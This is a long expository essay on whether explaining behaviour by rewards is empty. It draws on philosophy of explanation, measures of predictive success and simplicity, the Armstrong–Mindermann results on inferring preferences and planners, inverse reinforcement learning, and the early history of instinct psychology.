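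A pattern is more *stringent* if its conditions are harder to satisfy. For Kitcher, a set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and has more stringent ones. Without the stringency requirement, no set could do better than the single pattern "P, therefore P", which yields every true statement through arguments such as "she drank coffee, therefore she drank coffee". Kitcher notes that any argument counts as an instance of a pattern with no conditions.

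This is roughly what happens to "he did it because it was rewarding" if R may be anything. We can derive that a man drowns a child by setting R to "the satisfaction of drowning the child", or that he saves the child by setting R to "the satisfaction of saving the child". Kitcher accepts a derivation only if we believe its premises, so he can accept only one of these for a given man. But if we can find out which satisfaction the man was after only by seeing what he did, the derivation's conclusion is a fact that the theorist already used to choose R.

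If R must be food, money or status, the pattern is much more stringent. Kitcher adds that people may not use a pattern selectively. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars, and agrees that its premises also hold for Venus, must also apply it to Venus. So if a theorist says that a man quit smoking because he valued his health more than his cigarettes, the theorist has to apply the same pattern to the man's neighbour. If the neighbour also values his health more, has heard the same warning and still smokes, the theorist has to give up part of the explanation.

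Kitcher's account therefore gives a reason to prefer a few general rewards, but it doesn't determine how few. All the rewards on a list can share one pattern, so adding status to food and money makes that pattern less stringent rather than adding another. It also lets the theorist derive more conclusions. Kitcher deliberately leaves open how to weigh stringency against the number of conclusions, and allows that in some cases there may be no answer.

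A more basic objection is that neat derivations need not be explanations. We can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the position of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but only the first derivation is an explanation. Kitcher hopes to show that the derivations we recognise as explanatory are the ones that unify best, and that our ideas about causes come from these derivations. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that this can't work, and that unifying power by itself doesn't settle whether an argument explains anything.

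Reward explanations are especially open to this worry, because theorists routinely infer rewards from behaviour and then derive the same behaviour from those rewards. If Barnes is right, a list of four rewards could neatly summarise what someone does even if none of them caused her to do it.

A reward may also explain one person's act and nothing else. For example, a widower might walk every Sunday to the bench where he proposed to his wife. The pleasure of sitting there explains nothing else that anybody does, but it may well be why he goes. We could call it a general reward such as attachment, but that wouldn't explain why he walks to the bench and not to the church where they were married. For people who think that explaining an act means identifying its cause, the pleasure of sitting on the bench is a good explanation if it is true, however many other rewards the theorist has named. So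 premise 2, read as a claim about explanation, looks plausible to someone who agrees with Kitcher but much less plausible to someone who thinks explanations identify causes.

### A framework and the models built in it

Evolutionary biology suggests an even better reason to reject the premise as it stands. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common if they help their bearers to reproduce. This idea alone rules out very little. A biologist can explain one species' horns by suggesting that they help in fights, and another's lack of horns by suggesting that they take too much energy to grow. But few biologists would conclude from this that explanations by natural selection are meaningless.

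The reason is that biologists can build specific models within the framework, and these models can be wrong. Kitcher describes a city where, over a century, about 1.04 boys are born for every girl. The explanation is that selection tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and that more boys than girls die before reaching it. For the numbers to even out, a boy's chance of surviving to that age must be about 1/1.04, or 96 per cent, of a girl's. If boys and girls had always survived equally well, the explanation would fail. In a population where a boy's chance had long been only 90 per cent of a girl's, the model implies about 1.11 boys per girl at birth.

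Reward explanations can work the same way. If the theorist may choose what each plate was worth, the prediction-error rule fits almost any history with a new food. But once he fixes the woman's starting expectation, the worth of a plate and her learning rate, the rule determines all her later expectations. If she could report them accurately, any difference from the predicted values would show that his explanation was wrong.

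A framework can fit everything without being faulty, as long as nobody counts the fit as evidence for it. But an explanation within the framework is faulty if it commits to nothing that could turn out false. One way to make such a commitment is to keep the list of rewards short. Another is to make a specific claim about one man's insurance policy, which could turn out false even if the list of rewards is endless.

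This defence is a little too easy, because people can build a specific model in almost any framework. An Adlerian could reasonably predict that people who score highly on a test of inferiority feelings at twenty will commit more crimes by forty, but that would do little to justify Adler's readiness to explain a child he had never met. A framework is worth keeping if people do build such models in it and some of them pass tests that they could easily have failed. It also helps if what people learn from one model carries over to the next. For example, a learning rate measured with food might also predict how fast someone learns about money. If every new behaviour needs its own learning rate, the framework only provides a notation for describing behaviour.

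Whether a theory stays testable also depends on how people respond when its predictions fail. Popper thought that some early versions of Marx's theory of history made testable predictions, which turned out to be false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. In his view a framework can lose its testability over time, but it can also gain it, since he believed that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. This makes it hard to dismiss a framework just because nobody has yet built a good model in it, although after several decades without one it may be reasonable to give up on it.

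### Putting a number on emptiness

How much an account rules out is a matter of degree, and economists have ways of measuring it. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, considers theories that pick out some of the possible outcomes and say that the actual outcome will be among them. He scores them by

m = r − a,

where r is the *hit rate*, the share of observations that the theory gets right, and a is the *area*, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows.

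A woman who drinks tea or coffee on each of five evenings can produce 32 sequences. An account of her choices scores 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the share of sequences it allows. A theorist who may choose any reward allows all 32, so he is always right and scores 1 − 32/32 = 0. The claim that she strictly alternates allows only two sequences, so it scores 1 − 2/32, or about 0.94, if it is right. "She drinks tea on at least three evenings" allows 16 and scores 0.5 if it is right. "She drinks the same thing every evening" allows two, and if she alternates it scores 0 − 2/32, or about −0.06, slightly less than the theorist who allows everything.

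The theory also has to do well on more than one person. If three people in ten alternate, strict alternation scores 0.3 − 0.0625, or about 0.24. The unrestricted theory still scores 0, whatever the ten people drink.

The theorist could cheat by announcing after the fifth evening that his theory had been "tea, coffee, tea, coffee, tea" all along. This theory allows one sequence and scores 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97, which is better than strict alternation. The score is only valid if *a* counts every sequence the theorist was prepared to accommodate before he looked, and for someone who retrofits rewards that is all 32. The formula can't detect retrofitting by itself, so someone has to write down the admissible rewards first.

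Selten's measure also counts a near miss as a miss. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form*, illustrate the problem with two theories about a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One predicts that the second number is larger than the first. The other allows every other cell of a grid drawn over the square of possible pairs, like the black squares on a chessboard. Both theories allow half of the possibilities, so they have the same area. But every point is near a black square, so the chessboard theory is always close to being right and we learn almost nothing from it.

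Their alternative, *restrictiveness*, measures how badly a theory fits made-up data. A computer generates many random data sets, finds the version of the theory that fits each one best, and averages the remaining error. The score is this average divided by the average error of a simple baseline. It ranges from 0, for a theory that can fit anything, to 1, for a theory that fits random data no better than the baseline. The theory that the second number is larger scores about 0.30, and the chessboard scores about 0.02.

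In the drinks example, we can measure error by the number of evenings a theory gets wrong and use "always tea" as the baseline. If the sequences are random, the baseline gets 2.5 of the five evenings wrong on average. Strict alternation can start with either drink, so the theorist picks the version that fits better and gets about 1.56 evenings wrong on average. The theory's restrictiveness is 1.56/2.5, or about 0.63. An unrestricted reward never gets an evening wrong, so its restrictiveness is 0.

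Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to theories of how people value gambles. They used 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes, and the sums of money that 179 people had said were worth as much to them as each gamble. In *cumulative prospect theory*, people distort both the prizes and the probabilities. The version tested treats a prize z as worth z^α and gives the larger prize, which has probability p, the weight

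w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If α, γ and δ are all 1, a gamble's value is its average payout, so a one-in-ten chance of 100 is worth 10. If γ is 0.5 instead, the weight on the prize rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and the same gamble is worth 25.

The researchers also measured *completeness*, or how well a theory fits real people. It is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline, here the average payout, that the theory achieves on data that weren't used to set its parameters. Prospect theory had a completeness of 0.95. *Disappointment aversion*, a rival theory in which people dislike results that fall short of what the gamble was worth to them, had a completeness of only 0.27.

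But prospect theory's restrictiveness was only 0.28, compared with 0.47 for its rival. The random data in this test obeyed two sensible rules, that a gamble is worth something between its two prizes and that a plainly better gamble is worth more. Given enough data, prospect theory would have done well with almost any population whose valuations obeyed these rules. It did better on real people than on random data, so its success still counts, but it is less impressive than 0.95 suggests.

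This result is a problem for the view that a small set of rewards is what makes an explanation meaningful. Prospect theory has only three adjustable numbers, yet it can fit most of what people might sensibly do. Fudenberg and colleagues also compared two models of how people play unfamiliar games, one with two adjustable numbers and the other with one, and found them almost equally restrictive. The number of parts in a theory is a poor guide to how much it rules out, and there is no reason to expect the number of rewards to be a better one.

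Fixing a theory's parameters, which turns a general framework into a specific model, may account for most of what the theory rules out. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measured this for one theory, prospect theory, using the same gambles and a related scale from 0 to 1. The theory scored 0.14 for restrictiveness with its parameters left free. The score rose to 0.956 when she drew them from the range that earlier studies had found plausible, without using data from the people whose choices she was trying to predict.

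Fixing the numbers in advance made the theory less accurate. Its completeness fell from 0.972 to 0.641, about two thirds of the original value. With gambles in which people could only lose money, even numbers based on earlier studies of losses did worse than guessing the midpoint between the two outcomes. This was mainly because fitting people's answers to the largest gambles required a value of α that earlier studies had made very unlikely. Setting the numbers after seeing the answers would have given a completeness of 0.98.

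## Whether simplicity picks out the right reward

Under the small-set demand, rewards must be simple as well as few. A reward can be simple because it is short to state, because it depends on few features of the world, or because the nervous system can easily detect it. A reward that is simple in one of these ways is often not simple in another.

"Having many surviving descendants" is short to state, but no nerve cell responds to it, and most of the descendants are born after the animal dies. The tongue, by contrast, detects sweetness almost at once, but a chemist would need a long list to say which molecules are sweet, since sugar, saccharin and aspartame have quite different structures.

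Measuring simplicity by the number of features a reward depends on gives different answers again. The five-evening table of rewards for tea and coffee depends on a single feature, the date, yet it grows by an entry every evening. A reward for a warm, dry, quiet, well-lit room depends on four features and fits in one line.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have made some of these ideas precise. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) collects playful goals that people invented as scored games, and writes each as a program that turns a record of behaviour into points. The length of such a program is one measure of how briefly a reward can be stated.

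Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, work with rewards that may change over time. They remark that infinitely many such rewards fit any given policy, so finding just any one is "not particularly meaningful". This is close to the complaint behind the demand for a small set of rewards. They propose looking for either the reward that changes least often or the one built from the fewest features.

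Counting the features a reward uses and counting how often it changes can give different answers about which reward is simpler. If a woman's liking for tea grows a little every evening, her reward uses one feature but keeps changing. If she cares only about tea until she moves house, and only about quiet afterwards, her reward changes once but needs two features.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) measures simplicity differently, by the number of nodes in a reward machine. A reward machine is a reward rule with a memory, drawn as a set of nodes, and the fewer it has, the simpler it is. If the only situation is "evening", a machine that rewards changing drinks needs two nodes, one for evenings after tea and one for evenings after coffee.

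### What a short description saves

Theorists have developed length further than the other measures. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object as the length of the shortest program in some standard programming language that prints the object. No procedure can compute it in every case, so in practice people use the length of the shortest program they have found.

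Suppose a woman strictly alternates between tea and coffee from one evening to the next, and a theorist wants rewards that fit her choices. He can use a table of which drink was rewarding each evening, which takes one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per evening because there are two drinks. Or he can use the rule "change is rewarding". Suppose the rule takes 20 bits, including one for her first drink.

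For five evenings, the table takes 5 bits and the rule takes 20, so the table is the simpler account. For 100 evenings, the table takes 100 bits and the rule still takes 20. The rule is the simpler account once there are more than 20 evenings.

The rule can be shorter than the table even if she sometimes breaks it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) scores imperfect rules in a standard way, by adding the length of the rule to the length of whatever else one needs to reconstruct the data. Specifying one evening out of 100 takes about 7 bits. If she repeats the previous night's drink on five evenings, the rule and its exceptions take 20 + 35 = 55 bits, which is still shorter than the table. With twelve exceptions they take 104 bits, which is longer than the table.

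The rule can also save bits by covering more people. For fifty people who strictly alternate drinks over five evenings, tables take 250 bits in total. The rule takes 69, with 20 bits for the first person and one more for each of the others to specify which drink came first. A short reward therefore shortens the overall description when it covers many cases, which is probably the best reason for asking that rewards be both simple and general.

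This doesn't quite support the demand for a small set of rewards, though, because a reward can shorten a description by covering many cases of the same kind of behaviour. Suppose a widower walks to the same bench every Sunday for ten years, or about 520 times. Citing the pleasure of sitting there would shorten a description of his Sundays considerably.

Describing something by its goals isn't always shorter than describing its mechanism. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are shorter. For a thermostat, "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary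 numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues calculated this for an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their program worked out how probable the object's path would be if it were heading for one of the balloons, and how probable if it were merely reacting to whatever was in front of it. The grid allowed 4²⁴ fixed ways of reacting but only four goals. Specifying one way of reacting takes 48 bits and specifying a goal takes 2, so a goal that fits the path at all has a large advantage. The program classified some paths as goal-directed and others as mere reactions.

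However, the program's length doesn't include the planner. Orseau and colleagues noticed that in some versions of their method this could make everything look like an agent, and suggested counting each bit of a goal's description twice to compensate. With the tea drinker, the planner does so little that the reduction in length hardly depends on the reward. "She alternates" is about as short as "change is rewarding, and she picks the more rewarding drink", because the regularity in her evenings makes a short description possible with or without a reward.

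### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest account that fits, can identify a person's reward when nobody knows how rational she is. They describe a person by a planner P and a reward function R, and call the pair *compatible* with her policy π if P(R) = π. They assume an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer can't help.

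Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the given policy. Suppose a woman eats when she is hungry and declines when she is full, and a theorist claims that she hates all food. A planner that produces "eat when hungry, decline when full" from any reward will produce it from hatred of food, and also from an unrelated reward such as a love of stamps.

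The five-evening recipe gives a reward that fits whatever the agent does, assuming she chooses well. If the theorist can also choose the planner, every reward fits her behaviour. Observing her in new environments can narrow down the rewards if the planner is known, but not if the theorist is free to choose it.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. A helper's *regret* is how much worse she does, by her own reward, than if the helper had done the best thing for her:

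Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s).

Here π is the helper's policy, V^π(s) is the total reward she can expect from situation s onwards if the helper follows π, and V\*(s) is the highest such total any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the helper might follow, some reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value.

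Suppose the helper serves her one of two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst mistake is to serve a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. A helper who always serves tea risks losing the full 2, while one who tosses a coin risks losing 1 on average. The helper can't rule out the reward functions that would lead to these losses, because her behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

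### Three bad accounts that are nearly as short as any

A theorem that allows any planner whatever is not very worrying by itself, because most of those planners are absurd. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't exclude three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
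- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the five-evening recipe's reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

On one of these accounts, the woman who eats when hungry cares about nothing and eats by reflex. On another, she values doing whatever she does. On a third, she hates doing whatever she does and always chooses what she hates most.

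The proof that these are short compares them with the policy itself. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so K(π) is at most K(P, R) plus a few bits. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the degenerate pairs from it, so K(degenerate pair) is at most K(π) plus a few bits. Together these give

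K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(P, R) + c

for every compatible pair (P, R), including the shortest one. The constant c depends on the programming language. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and c is 200, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,200.

A pair with the opposite reward is just as hard to exclude. Let −P be the planner that treats any reward the way P treats its negative. Then (−P)(−R) = P(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel, and including them adds almost no complexity. For example, someone who wants to win at chess and plays well would be described as wanting to lose and being very bad at it.

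These results are a problem for the demand for a small set of simple rewards, because it restricts only the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting the complexity of the reward alone wouldn't help. The simplest reward is 0 for everything, and the planner can then contain the whole policy. If only the planner is limited, the reward can contain the policy instead. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but one can build others that use the first pair in half of the situations and the second pair in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much either, although the proof for two of the pairs then needs a planner that can read the program that computes the reward.

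Some rival pairs don't look absurd. In a blog post on the same idea, Armstrong describes an agent that can press two buttons and an outsider who can press a third. The agent starts by pressing its first button and switches to its other button each time the outsider presses his. It may value pressing the first button, in which case the outsider is doing something like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing the second, in which case he is freeing it from a tiresome obligation. Or his button may change which of the two it enjoys pressing. Knowing the agent's entire program does not settle which of these explanations is right.

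### Is the right account longer?

The argument so far shows that simplicity does not rule out bad accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that choosing the simplest account would favour bad ones, because a *reasonable* pair, one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is much longer than the degenerate pairs. They present this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

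Part of their case is that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A reasonable account has to imply how strong the effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. The degenerate accounts need none of this detail, since two of them imply that she never makes a mistake and the third that she always makes the worst one possible.

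They add that human judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people may change their minds about a puzzle of choice after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable account therefore seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. People have also looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one.

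This argument overlooks that a reasonable account may be very complicated and still be the shortest way of generating behaviour that is itself very complicated. Suppose the woman does have certain wants and ways of pursuing them. The shortest program for her behaviour might then consist of a description of the wants, a description of the ways of pursuing them, and a step that applies one to the other. Each degenerate account has to contain some program for her behaviour, so it would contain this one plus a little extra code, and would be slightly longer. Occam's razor would then pick the right account.

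A critic can also object that the argument would prove too much, because the same reasoning would show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, and few people draw that conclusion. A physicist splits the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty and that the only law is "and then all these events happen", or that the initial conditions contain the whole of history and the laws do nothing. These proposals are hardly longer than the shortest account of that history, because they can use that account to specify the events.

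The critic is right that nobody has proved the conjecture. The theorems show that the degenerate accounts are almost as short as the shortest one, but not that the reasonable account is much longer. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because physicists can see the same laws applied to a new state of the world at every moment, while an observer sees the woman's planner applied to only one reward function, her own. It would help a little if many people shared a planner, because that would rule out the planner that ignores rewards, which gives everyone the same policy. But the planner that takes the highest immediate reward would still fit everybody, given a different reward function tailored to each person.

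Defenders of the conjecture can add that a reasonable account implies both her behaviour and a map of her mistakes. If the map is largely independent of the behaviour, a program that produces both has to be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, much as a compressed file of two unrelated photographs is larger than a file of one. But the critic's point is that the two may not be independent, so this argument doesn't settle the matter.

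A more serious doubt about the critic's hypothesis is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain habits, moods, reflexes and much else, rather than a planner and a reward. Someone would still have to decide whether a smoker's craving is part of what he wants or part of what stops him from getting it, and they couldn't decide that from the program's length.

### The choice of language

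Even if the right account is the shortest, it may be only a few bits shorter than the next. That small margin could still be decisive if we could trust it, because the usual way of turning length into probability gives each account a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. An account that is 10 bits shorter is then 1,024 times as probable.

These lengths, however, depend on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this number can be arbitrarily large. In a language designed for the purpose, a single 0 could stand for the reasonable pair. Their theorems assume a "reasonable" language, in which building the degenerate pairs takes little code, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

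With the tea drinker, the problem goes away in time. The rule might take 3 bits in a language with a ready-made word for change and 200 in a clumsy one, but after enough evenings it will be shorter than the table in either language. People usually defend simplicity's dependence on language this way, and Orseau and colleagues rely on the same point when they say that the initial bias soon vanishes as evidence comes in.

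But two pairs compatible with the same policy always predict the same behaviour, so observing more behaviour cannot separate them. The difference in their complexity stays at a few bits, and changing the description language can reverse it.

One could choose a language to suit the animal, in which "sweet" is a single word because the tongue has a receptor for sweetness. Rewards that are short to state would then more often be ones the animal can easily detect. But choosing this language would require examining the tongue first, so we would be identifying the reward mostly by that examination rather than by simplicity.

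It is also unclear why a shorter account should be more likely to be true. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls "simplicity" vague and finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It also quotes Sterkenburg (2025), who defends Occam's razor with an argument from statistical learning theory that does not assume the truth is simple. This kind of defence can justify using simple theories to predict new cases, as avoiding overfitting can, but it gives no reason to choose between two accounts of the tea drinker that make all the same predictions.

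It is not settled how far the difficulty extends to other measures of simplicity. Introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the other ways machine-learning researchers favour simple models, though he thought it suggestive. A theorist who measures simplicity by counting features, for example, would have to check whether the difficulty arises for that measure too.

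### How people judge explanations of behaviour

People often agree when they explain one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that do not come from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, suggest what one such assumption might be. They told people that Lori arrived at a meeting where Alice, Bob and Carol were already sitting in a row, and showed them where she sat. In one version she sat as near as possible to Alice and as far as possible from Carol. People then rated 13 explanations from 1 to 7, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" and "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far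 from Carol".

An explanation has *rational support* if someone with the wants it describes would probably have chosen that seat. To measure simplicity, the researchers drew each explanation as a network of variables, such as where Alice sat and what Lori chose. For each variable, they multiplied the number of values it could take by the number of possible combinations of values for the variables feeding into it. The simplicity score was 1 divided by the sum of these products.

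A later experiment varied what a person believed instead of what he wanted. People read that a man liked or disliked clowns and had booked a seat at a show with three stages. They rated explanations such as "he believed that the clown would be on stage A". The table shows how well four ways of scoring the explanations correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

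| Scoring | Lori, 105 people | Lori, 85 more people | Likes clowns | Dislikes clowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity alone | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rational support alone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Both, combined as probabilities | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Both, simply multiplied | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Simplicity alone can't pick out the right reward, since "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" and "Lori wanted to sit far from Alice" are equally simple. In Lori's case, simplicity did improve the match with people's ratings when it was multiplied by a measure of how well the seat served her supposed wants. When she sat near Alice, for example, people rated "near Alice" higher than "near Alice, but far from Bob and Carol", by an average of 1 point in the first group and 0.64 in the second. However, a different statistical analysis, better suited to ratings, did not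 confirm that difference. People also rated "near Alice and far from Carol" about as highly as "near Alice", so adding a second want that also fitted the seat seems to have lowered the rating very little.

The researchers checked whether they had left out explanations people would prefer. They asked 45 other people to come up with their own, and all but six of the answers were on the original list.

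Adding simplicity made the match worse in the case of the clowns. People appear to mind extra desires a little and extra beliefs not at all. This preference is lopsided, because a theorist can fit an explanation to behaviour after the fact as easily by choosing what someone believed as by choosing what they wanted.

Jern and colleagues measured how satisfying people found the explanations. Since Lori is fictional, there was no fact about what she wanted, and the results don't show that simple explanations are more often true. They suggest that people begin by assuming that others act sensibly. This is an assumption about the planner, and it makes the reversed and degenerate accounts sound silly.

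The researchers also distinguish the number of causes in an explanation from the number of *root* causes. Suppose Lori and Alice are on one team, Carol is on another, and the teams dislike each other. Lori then wants to be near Alice and away from Carol, but both wants have the same root cause. The requirement for a small set of rewards is better understood as a limit on root causes rather than on aims.

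### Assumptions about the planner

If the reward and the planner can't both be inferred from behaviour, one can assume something about one of them and infer the other. Chan, Critch and Dragan tried this in *Human irrationality* (2021) with simulated people whose rewards they had chosen. They made these people short-sighted, too optimistic or irrational in other ways, and had a program infer which of 64 possible rewards each one had.

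When the program had a correct model of people's irrationality, it often learned more from them than it could have from perfectly rational people. All but one of the kinds of irrationality tested were more informative than rationality at some strength. In the driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals her preference. But when the program wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from random slips, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether.

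In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly pick one assumption and state it explicitly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where the reward is obvious. For example, a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the player's choices reveal beliefs rather than the reward, given some limits on the form those beliefs can take. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also takes the reward as known and infers what simulated drivers fail to attend to. It leaves inferring both together to future work.

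*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that a preference for simplicity won't recover true preferences in general. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and using those examples to learn to infer rewards from behaviour on other tasks. This works only to the extent that people pursue rewards in the same way on both sets of tasks.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, so her early choices are poor. They assume either that her average shortfall shrinks to zero or that she eventually chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In each case, they prove either that certain methods will recover her reward to a known accuracy or that no guarantee is possible.

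Other researchers put the assumptions into a *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) centres its prior for rewards on zero, on the grounds that it is safer to assume no reward when there is little information. The paper also treats every degree of altruism as equally likely and assumes that agents are mostly consistent but occasionally lapse.

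Priors like these can at least be inspected, but a prior that looks neutral may still be biased. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that priors it constructs for one environment can be biased in another. In its example, the agent has two possible policies, and the prior favours one before anyone has seen the agent act in the second environment.

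Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that assumptions could also come from how the agent works inside. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that almost certainly beats his, though he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Both explanations fit the call, but their rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we might see whether she had worked out her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because they were high or because they were low. We would still have to know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" actually represented her chance of winning.

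### Compressing behaviour and identifying its reward

Suppose a woman strictly alternates between tea and coffee for 100 evenings. "Change is rewarding" and "she alternates between tea and coffee" compress the record about equally well, but they may lead to different predictions about the next evening. A woman who finds change rewarding might well accept cocoa if someone offers it, while the description of her habit gives no reason to expect that. If she does accept it, a theorist has some reason to prefer the reward explanation, because it predicted something new.

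Now suppose we know what she would do with cocoa and in every other situation. We would have nothing left to predict, but many pairs of planner and reward would still fit her behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) makes the similar point that there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attributing a goal to a system indicates only how well a formal model fits it.

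That conclusion seems too strong for people, because their brains and self-reports might supply evidence that a list of their actions doesn't. It is about right for an account whose only merit is that it compresses the actions. Any account compatible with the tea drinker's actions is enough to predict whether she will choose tea or coffee. But someone who wants to please her has to know which account is true, because on the reversed account she hates change, and it would be kind to serve her the same drink every night.

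## Few basic rewards or many

Psychologists have twice tried to explain most behaviour with a short list of basic motives. Early in the twentieth century the motives were instincts, and in the 1940s they were bodily drives. Both lists grew, and critics of both complained that theorists added a motive whenever they met a new kind of behaviour. The complaint was much fairer about instincts than about drives.

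### Thousands of instincts

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), William McDougall traced human conduct to eleven instincts, including flight, curiosity, pugnacity, self-assertion and the parental instinct. He defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice certain things, feel a particular emotion about them and act in a particular way. An instinct explains behaviour in a similar way to a reward, though it isn't quite the same thing. "He opened the box out of curiosity" and "he opened the box because finding out is rewarding" both explain the act by a basic human want.

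Other psychologists soon made their own lists. James Angell's, also from 1908, had 17 instincts, and Robert Woodworth's had about 110 by 1921. They also disagreed about how to divide instincts up. In 1924 the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard compared several of the lists in *Instinct*. Kirkpatrick's had one instinct for fighting and another for fighting over mates, though Bernard thought both probably used the same nerves and muscles. Warren's treated wearing clothes as a defensive instinct. Woodworth's included sneezing, limping and asking questions.

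In *Are There Any Instincts?*, read to the American Psychological Association in December 1919, the psychologist Knight Dunlap attacked the way McDougall made such lists. He accepted that people do some things they have never learned, such as a newborn's sucking, which is a definite set of movements that follows definite stimuli. But McDougall grouped activities by their results. His instinct of flight included everything an animal does that gets it away from danger, whatever the movements and feelings involved. Dunlap compared these groups to the headings in a filing system. One can file the same activities under two, twenty or a thousand headings, and this is harmless unless someone mistakes a heading for a force in the mind. He complained that one writer had inferred from the "pugnacious instinct" that there must always be wars.

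Classifying activities by their results also puts the same activity in several categories. A man chasing a deer and a man chasing a potential mate make many of the same movements. Dunlap was sure that everything an animal can do helps it to reproduce at one time or another, so a theorist who takes the "reproductive instinct" for a real force can find it behind any act. He thought that Freud's followers had done this with sex, reducing the list of instincts to one and using it to explain everything.

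Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese student at Berkeley, went further in *Giving Up Instincts in Psychology* (1921). He objected that psychologists who call an act instinctive stop asking how the animal came to do it. He later studied one such act, rat-killing, by raising kittens under different conditions. Of 21 kittens that grew up watching their mothers kill rats, 18 became rat-killers, compared with 9 of 20 raised alone and 3 of 18 raised with a rat for company. Kuo remarked in 1930 that anyone who credits cats with an instinct to kill rats must also credit them with an instinct to love rats.

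Bernard wanted to find out how common it had become to name instincts. He and his assistants searched 495 books by 412 authors and collected 14,046 mentions of instincts, which he sorted into 5,759 types. They included an instinct to sleep with one's feet toward the light, a boy's instinct to run to fires, and an instinct to avoid eating the apples from one's own orchard. The list kept growing almost as fast with each author he added.

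Bernard's figure doesn't show that any psychologist believed in thousands of instincts. He searched some novels, travel books and newspaper articles as well as textbooks. His total includes 2,474 types of reaction that somebody had called "instinctive", and hundreds of entries that only describe instincts as base, crude or natural. He counted 1,594 types as specific instincts and arranged most of those under 22 headings.

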